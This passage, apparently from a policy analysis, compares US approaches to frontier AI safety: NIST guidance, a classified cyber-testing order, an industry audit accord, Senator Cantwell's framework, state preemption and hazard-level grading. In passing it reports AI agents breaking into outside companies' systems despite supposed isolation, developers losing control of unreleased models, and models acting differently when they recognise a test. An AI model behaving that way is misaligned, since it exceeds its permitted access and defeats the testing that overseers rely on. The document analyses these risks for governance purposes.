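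NIST is also updating its advice on enterprise risk. *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) describes a draft that includes super intelligence among the technologies whose risks an organisation should manage together. The draft is meant to help organisations express those risks in "financial, mission, and reputational terms", so that executives can compare them with other risks. Under this approach, B would get serious attention only if the example company counted public safety as part of its mission.

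The advantage of separate documents is that NIST can publish them quickly. The incident practices came out about three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But a reviewer who asks a developer only whether it follows the AI RMF will miss most of NIST's current guidance on frontier models. The revised framework should at least direct developers to the other documents.

### The White House's tests and the companies' auditors

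In June 2026, the White House's Executive Order 14409 created a separate, classified process for measuring frontier models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the process. The director of the NSA sets a secret threshold and decides which models meet it. If a model does, the government asks a participating developer for access to it for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "trusted partners".

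The federation objects that nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, while government agencies make the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, since none exist.

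The proposal for outside assessors seems right. If the NSA set the threshold too high, the error might stay hidden until a model that had passed helped someone carry out an attack. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could use them to train models to pass and attackers could learn from them. But the government could publish how often its tests misjudge a model without publishing the tests.

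The order covers only cyber capabilities, and its 30-day window would be too short for some other dangers. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial worked in the laboratory for eight weeks, so the government could not repeat even that trial in 30 days. For B, the government would have to begin testing earlier or rely on written tests, which are weaker evidence of practical skill.

In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. It had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). Outside reviewers can't use an unreleased framework to judge whether a model is safe enough, though developers may have good reasons to cooperate with it.

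On 29 September, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The government may also let the industry create its own body to set safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Such a body could take over some of the work that would otherwise fall to NIST.

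Under the accord, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reported on 6 December in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

Outside auditors could meet a need identified in a January 2026 paper on auditing by Miles Brundage and colleagues, which found that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. However, the deadline for hiring auditors comes before the dates for the control standards, so auditors may at first have little to check a company against except its own rules. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can also replace one it finds too critical.

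Even without an agreed limit, an auditor could answer some important questions. For B, an auditor with access to the company's systems could test whether the monitoring works independently of the safeguards, and the result could change the estimated probability by a factor of fifty.

### What Congress could require

The proposals before Congress differ mainly in whether NIST would advise developers or set rules for them. S. 3952, a bill by Senator Todd Young and co-sponsored by Senator Maria Cantwell, would write NIST's AI centre into law and direct it to develop voluntary testing standards.

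Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed going much further in October 2026. Her plan, described in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), would have NIST write enforceable standards for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. Developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards. Government and outside experts would keep testing models, and developers would have to report serious incidents.

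In September, a coalition of 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders with similar demands. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), the coalition asks Congress to give the government, not AI companies, the power to set binding safety standards. The table compares these proposals with the executive order.

| Proposal | Who sets the limit | What counts as catastrophic | NIST's role |
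|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3952 | Nobody; the testing standards are voluntary | The bill concerns testing, not a limit on catastrophic risk | Develops the standards through its AI centre |
| Cantwell's framework | The federal government | Cyberattacks, CBRN threats, loss of human control, automated AI improvement, and agents that escape secure tests | Writes the binding standards with other agencies |
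| Coalition letter | The federal government, and states that want to go further | "Catastrophic and plausibly existential risks", with no list or figure | Not specified |
| Executive Order 14409 | The director of the NSA | Advanced cyber capabilities above a classified threshold | The Federation of American Scientists wants it to publish the criteria for trusted partners |

Cantwell's list best matches the example register, because it covers both B and C. It also resembles the dangers named in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which mentions cyberattacks, biological misuse, autonomy and alignment. Cantwell's list does not include slow damage to society, although other parts of her framework deal with children, workers and the use of AI in important decisions.

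None of the proposals in the table specifies a public maximum probability of catastrophe. Cantwell wants NIST's standards to be measurable and based on risk, so NIST would have to prescribe a risk tolerance, which it declined to do in the AI RMF. The reasons for leaving a tolerance out of a voluntary, general framework would not apply to a binding standard for a few frontier developers.

The framework has no legislative text yet, and Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the method of enforcement is undecided. A committee aide said enforcement could include civil or criminal penalties. At the time, Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on a separate AI bill without Cantwell's involvement.

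### One national rule or many

The libertarian Cato Institute responded to Cantwell's plan two days later in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026). Cato accepted that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only if the framework replaced state laws with one national rule. It argued that differing rules for other digital technologies had been costly and confusing. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, has also said that a federal standard must address the growing patchwork of state laws, though he wants "independent judges" to have a role in AI safety.

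The coalition instead wants Congress to set a minimum that states can add to. Suppose Congress limited the probability of an attack like B to 1 in a million per year, and California chose 1 in 100 million. A developer that released the same model everywhere would have to meet California's limit. Cato would see this as one state deciding for the whole country, while the coalition would see it as protection for people if Congress set a weak standard.

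It is easy to exaggerate what a patchwork of state rules would cost frontier developers. If all 50 states required separate assessments at $2 million each, the total would be $100 million, a tenth of the annual profit the example company expects from its new model. Three of the states that have acted so far also define reportable incidents identically. Contradictory rules would be a more serious problem than duplicate paperwork, because a company could not obey both however much it spent.

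Replacing state laws would therefore be reasonable if Congress adopted binding limits at least as strict as theirs, but not if the federal standard were voluntary, because developers would then have fewer obligations than they do now.

There is also a case against any binding rules. NIST made the AI RMF voluntary so that organisations of every size and sector could adapt it, and it calls the framework a "living document". Because AI changes quickly, a rule requiring a particular safeguard could become obsolete as fast as NIST's 2024 findings on biological threats did.

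The coalition replies that technology companies have repeatedly shown they can't be trusted to set their own safety rules. It points to AI incidents over the summer of 2026 and argues that developers have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. It also says that voluntary disclosure covers only what the companies allow.

Congress could set a firm limit on the probability of a catastrophe and still let each developer choose how to stay below it, while NIST updated the tests. Cantwell's plan already calls for regular updates. Voluntary guidance can also be slow to change, as the unfinished draft of AI 800-1 shows.

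The Federation of American Scientists argues that nobody should accept the safety of AI entirely on faith in an institution. This applies to governments as well as companies, so a mandatory standard would improve on a company's promise only if outsiders could also check the government's judgement.

### Grading AI by hazard level

In November 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposed that NIST and other agencies set hazard levels for AI, modelled on the categories used for nuclear and biological hazards. This would let regulators decide in advance which safeguards each level requires, and act without first settling the dispute about C's probability.

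The US Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into three main hazard categories, ranging from those where an accident's significant effects would be local to those where an accident could have significant effects beyond the site. Analysts base the category largely on how much radioactive material is present, assuming that the safety systems have failed. Biological laboratories have four biosafety levels, each with stricter containment than the one below.

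AI developers already use something similar. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by the evaluator METR, lists capability thresholds among the features shared by 12 companies' policies. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, had "AI Safety Levels" loosely based on biosafety levels. If federal agencies set the levels instead, a developer could not redefine them when a competitor moved ahead.

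The main difficulty is that an AI model's capabilities are less stable than a quantity of plutonium. The same model can answer questions in a chat window or, with the right software, write and run code for days. NIST, NSA and CISA define an agent as a system that typically combines at least one model with software and tools, and may contain several smaller agents. A level assigned to the model alone could become wrong as soon as engineers connect the model to new software or tools.

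Capability also depends on how many times a user can try. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in only 1% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Evaluators who gave the model one attempt at a task could rate it at a low level, even though an attacker with a modest budget and a way to recognise success would get capable help from it by trying repeatedly. Agencies would have to specify the number of attempts and the tools as carefully as the task itself.

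Biosafety offers a partial answer, because its levels depend on the work as well as the microbe. Laboratory staff can test blood samples for HIV at level 2, but growing the virus in large quantities requires level 3. Regulators could likewise give one model different levels for different uses, and require a new assessment whenever its tools or access change. They should also grade each danger separately, since a model could be very good at cyberattacks and poor at biology.

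The nuclear practice of assuming that safety systems have failed is also worth copying. A developer might ask for a lower hazard level because its agent works on a sealed network. But Anthropic's models broke into real companies' systems when they were supposed to have no internet access, so a sealed network should count as a safeguard, not as a reason to call the agent less hazardous.

Levels would work best for B, where evaluators can test how much a model helps people with particular tasks. They would be less reliable for C, because a model might behave differently when it recognised a test. They would do little about slow societal harm, which depends heavily on how many people use a system. A diagnostic tool that weakens doctors' skills could do a thousand times more total harm in a thousand clinics than in one, even though its capabilities are the same.

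Models that anyone can download need the most cautious grading, because the developer can't recall the copies if the level later rises. Agencies should grade such a model before release, based on what it could do with the best tools attackers are likely to have over the next few years.
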